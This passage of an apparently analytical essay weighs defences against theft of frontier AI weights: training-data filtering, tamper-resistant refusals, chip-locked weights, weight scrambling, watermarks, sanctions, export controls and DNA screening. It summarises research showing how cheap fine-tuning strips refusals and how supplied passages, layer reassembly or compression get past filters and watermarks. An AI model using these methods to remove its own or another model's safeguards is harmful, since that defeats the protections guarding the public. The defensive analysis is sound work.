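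None of these uses requires the weights to be on a running server every day. A developer could keep one encrypted copy offline and restore it when someone has a good reason. That seems better than deletion for a model with research value. Deletion is clearly better for the dozens of surplus checkpoints that nobody plans to use, because almost nothing would be lost.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

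A developer can also remove texts about a dangerous subject before training. A thief needs little compute to train a model to stop refusing requests, but would still have to teach it the missing subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. A simple program searched the documents for terms connected with biological threats. Those with at least two such terms went to a small language model, and the ones it flagged were removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons.

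The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, while protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred.

That sounds like a determined attack, but it took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia accelerators. At $4 per accelerator per hour, it would cost

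17 × 2 × $4 = $136.

The filter therefore withstood an attack that almost anyone with the weights could afford. The experiment doesn't show what a state could do with a thousand times as much money and its own biologists to choose the texts.

A thief could also get around the filter without any training. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the question, the filtered models answered well. A thief with a collection of scientific papers could do the same. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, prevented this at first, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

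A developer could use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can consult through the model. To get the model's full abilities, a thief would then have to steal both the database and the weights.

A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for frontier models, though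 these are hundreds of times larger than any tested.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to be bad at the unwanted subject. Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on medical text in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the error.

They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to make the model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one. For a model with about one billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the new method, about 20 times as many. But the model was originally trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so a thief could undo the protection with about 0.01% of that amount. However, the treated model still did worse on medical questions after a longer attack.

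Surprisingly, fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens defeated a filter here, while 305 million tokens failed to defeat the one in *Deep Ignorance*. But the models, subjects and tests all differed. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is probably easier to relearn than answering difficult questions about viruses, because the model can improve just by picking up the style. So a claim that a filter "resists fine-tuning" means little unless it specifies which skill the attacker was trying to restore.

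*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a more worrying case in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on those genomes, which improved some of its dual-use abilities (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Many virus genomes are in public databases, so a thief could download them.

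The same paper describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then keep the complete model for trusted users and remove that part to make a reduced model for everyone else. This could help with products like Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. If the method worked on models that large, a thief who copied the public model's weights would no longer get the restricted abilities, and only the complete model would need the strongest protection.

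These methods suit biology better than hacking. A fact about a virus comes from particular texts, which a developer can find and remove. But a model finds security holes by understanding code, and removing that understanding would make it a poor programming assistant.

### Weights that resist a thief

Researchers have also tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates a thief's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails.

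The results so far are poor. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, in nine ways. For each attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than 10% of its general ability. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

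The TAR defense lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only about 18% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the original. No developer would want to sell a model that performed so poorly. Larger models were no safer. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 harmful examples.

Some defences stopped a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps, fewer than someone who stole a frontier model would use, and made only 2% of the examples harmful. Under these limits, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the same set of defences left every score at 0.82 or higher.

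A developer could try to control where the model runs instead of changing what it will do. The model file would always be encrypted, and only approved chips would contain the key. A thief who copied the file to any other machine would have meaningless numbers. Confidential computing already works partly like this, and RAND's proposed secure weight module would be a stronger version.

The lock fails if someone extracts the readable weights from an approved chip while the chip is running the model, because that copy will run anywhere. A thief might also obtain an approved machine with the key still in it. The chip could require regular permission from the developer to keep working, but then a fault in the permission system could also stop legitimate customers from using the model. Nobody seems to have demonstrated such a lock on a frontier model against skilled attackers.

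A cheaper idea is to keep scrambling the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Brown and colleagues tested this on a part of the model where two tables of weights, A and B, affect the result only through the product AᵀB. The server picks a table M and replaces A with (M⁻¹)ᵀA and B with MB. The product stays the same:

((M⁻¹)ᵀA)ᵀ(MB) = AᵀM⁻¹MB = AᵀB.

If M changes every hour, pieces that a thief copies at different hours no longer fit together. But the product stays constant, which gives the thief a reference point. The researchers used it to get a scrambled layer inside a smaller model working again after a few dozen training steps. Reassembling an entire model was much harder, so scrambling might delay a thief who has to steal the weights slowly, but it wouldn't stop one who can copy everything at once.

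### Tracing a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden label in a model's weights. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark that can record when and where the developer stored that copy. If each data centre's copy has its own label, the label in a stolen file identifies the data centre it came from.

The developer writes the label by moving a large number of weights up or down very slightly, in a secret pattern. A single changed weight proves nothing, since weights vary a lot anyway. But averaging over R weights according to the pattern reduces the random variation from σ to σ/√R. Brown and colleagues moved each weight by

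6σ/√R,

which is six times the variation left in the average. With a million weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of the normal spread, too little to affect the model noticeably, and the label still stands out to someone who knows the pattern.

Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole label.

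The researchers did not test whether someone could remove the watermark on purpose. A thief might also remove it by accident, because the compression method in the same study changes the weights drastically and then repairs the model with 50 million to a billion tokens of further training, far more than the watermark was tested against. A good test would compress and repair a watermarked model, then check whether the watermark could still be detected.

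Reading this watermark also requires the model file, because the label is in the weights, not the answers. Investigators can check a model that someone posts online or that police find on a seized server, but not one on an intelligence service's private network. In that case, they would have to look for the original model's odd mistakes in leaked answers. This is weaker evidence, because a model distilled from the original can make the same mistakes.

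Identification can show the developer which storage site leaked, so it can fix the vulnerability before storing the next model there. It can also provide evidence for a court or a government. But even a perfect identification doesn't undo the theft, because any copies that the police don't find still work.

### Punishing the thief

Criminal law works best against people the police can arrest. Linwei Ding lived in California, and a jury convicted him. American law allows up to 15 years in prison for each count of economic espionage, which should worry an engineer with a career and family to lose. Hackers who work for a foreign state from their own country have much less to fear. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

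Sanctions can put pressure on a company even when its staff can't be arrested. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions against Chinese developers that distil American models. One option was to put Moonshot on the entity list, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Transformer argued that this would discourage American firms from using Moonshot's models, and that Moonshot might lose enough business to change its behaviour. A company that built its products on stolen weights would be vulnerable in the same way if it wanted foreign customers, but a spy agency would not, because it has no customers to lose.

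States therefore have to deter one another. Gekker and colleagues want governments to state clearly how they would respond to the theft or sabotage of important AI systems. In simple terms, a theft is still worth attempting if

p × V − C − q × L > 0,

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the model, C the cost of the operation, q the chance that the victim identifies the thief and retaliates, and L the damage from the retaliation. The state in the earlier example, with a 20% chance of gaining a model worth $3 billion at an extra cost of $100 million, gains $500 million on average if nobody retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is 25%, the retaliation would have to cost it more than

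$500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion.

If the chance is 5%, the figure is $10 billion. Threats of that size are hard to believe, since a trade war would also hurt the country making them. Better detection makes smaller, more believable threats sufficient, so it helps with deterrence as well as with the developer's own defences.

Such deterrence has a mixed record. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It also never covered spying for national security, and both governments would surely describe a model that can find holes in any country's software as a national security matter.

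### Limiting the thief's chips

A thief who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the training of Chinese models. The same controls also limit how many copies of a stolen model a Chinese thief could run.

There is some evidence that export controls on chips work. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, or 8%. Transformer, which reported the comments, says Huawei is expected to produce 750,000 chips that year for all Chinese AI companies. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. He had a reason to blame the chip supply, because he was explaining to investors why he trailed his rivals, but he is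 unlikely to have invented a shortage that they could check with Huawei.

There is also evidence that companies get round the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and used remotely. Two bills before Congress that summer addressed these routes. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, and the Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power over the internet. Fist and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that data centres check the identity of customers who use large amounts of computing power.

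Liang's shortage is also a shortage for training, and running a finished model takes far less. Suppose that it takes 16 Huawei chips to replace a server with eight good accelerators, which can handle about 50 conversations at once. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could then run

16,000 ÷ 16 = 1,000 servers,

or about 50,000 conversations at once. That is plenty for hacking or for reading intercepted messages. Export controls may even make theft more attractive, because a company that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to use one.

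Controls on computing power matter more if the thief wants to automate AI research. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. A rival with the same weights and an eighth of the computing power would make slower progress. The controls hardly affect criminals, because a gang renting eight accelerators is too small to count as a large user under most schemes and can rent them under a false name.

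### Preparing the targets

The last chance to prevent harm from a stolen model is to protect its potential targets. For hacking, this means repairing software before anyone attacks it, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners can do with their early access to Mythos models. A stolen copy can't exploit the flaws they fix, and the repairs also protect against other models.

However, the partners can fix only what they control, and many hospitals, factories and town councils run old equipment that nobody updates. A developer that discovers a theft should consider giving many more defenders access to the model, so that they can search for the same flaws. Wider access creates more accounts that could be misused, but this matters much less once a thief has the model. The developer can widen access quickly only if it has planned ahead, and experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked plans for responding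 to security incidents third among all measures for cost-effectiveness.

Companies that make DNA to order are an important place for safeguards against biological weapons. Many of them compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A stolen model can explain how to build a virus, but most people would still have to buy the DNA.

Screening of DNA orders can miss dangerous sequences. In an experiment MIT researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After the team and the software's makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A state can avoid screening completely by making its own DNA.

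Guha and colleagues argue for controlling laboratories and raw materials. Their case is stronger after a model has been stolen, because a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used a stolen model, a free one or a textbook.

Nobody has tried most of these measures against a real theft of a frontier model, so the judgements in this table are rough:

| Measure | Criminals | Competitors | States |
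|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing training | Works while the developer waits | A rival may train its own model first | A state may support a rival that trains first |
| Deleting a model or storing it offline | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless the state already has a copy |
| Filtering the training data | Useful for biology, hardly for hacking | Little effect, since rivals want general ability | Weak, because a state has its own experts and texts |
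| Refusals that resist fine-tuning | Stop only careless thieves | Little effect | Almost none |
| Weights locked to approved chips | Strong if the lock works | Strong if the lock works | Uncertain, since a state may be able to break into the chip |
| Watermarks | Useful if the gang posts or sells the file | Useful if a court can order an inspection | Little use if the copy stays secret |
| Prosecution and sanctions | Depend on where the gang lives | Strong against companies with foreign customers | Weak |
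| Threats of retaliation between states | No direct effect | Some, if a state supports the company | Moderate at best |
| Export controls on chips | Very little, because one server is enough | Limit large-scale use | Limit large-scale use, but not hacking |
| Repairing software and screening DNA orders | Strong where defenders act in time | No effect on commercial use | Useful against hacking, weak against a state weapons programme |
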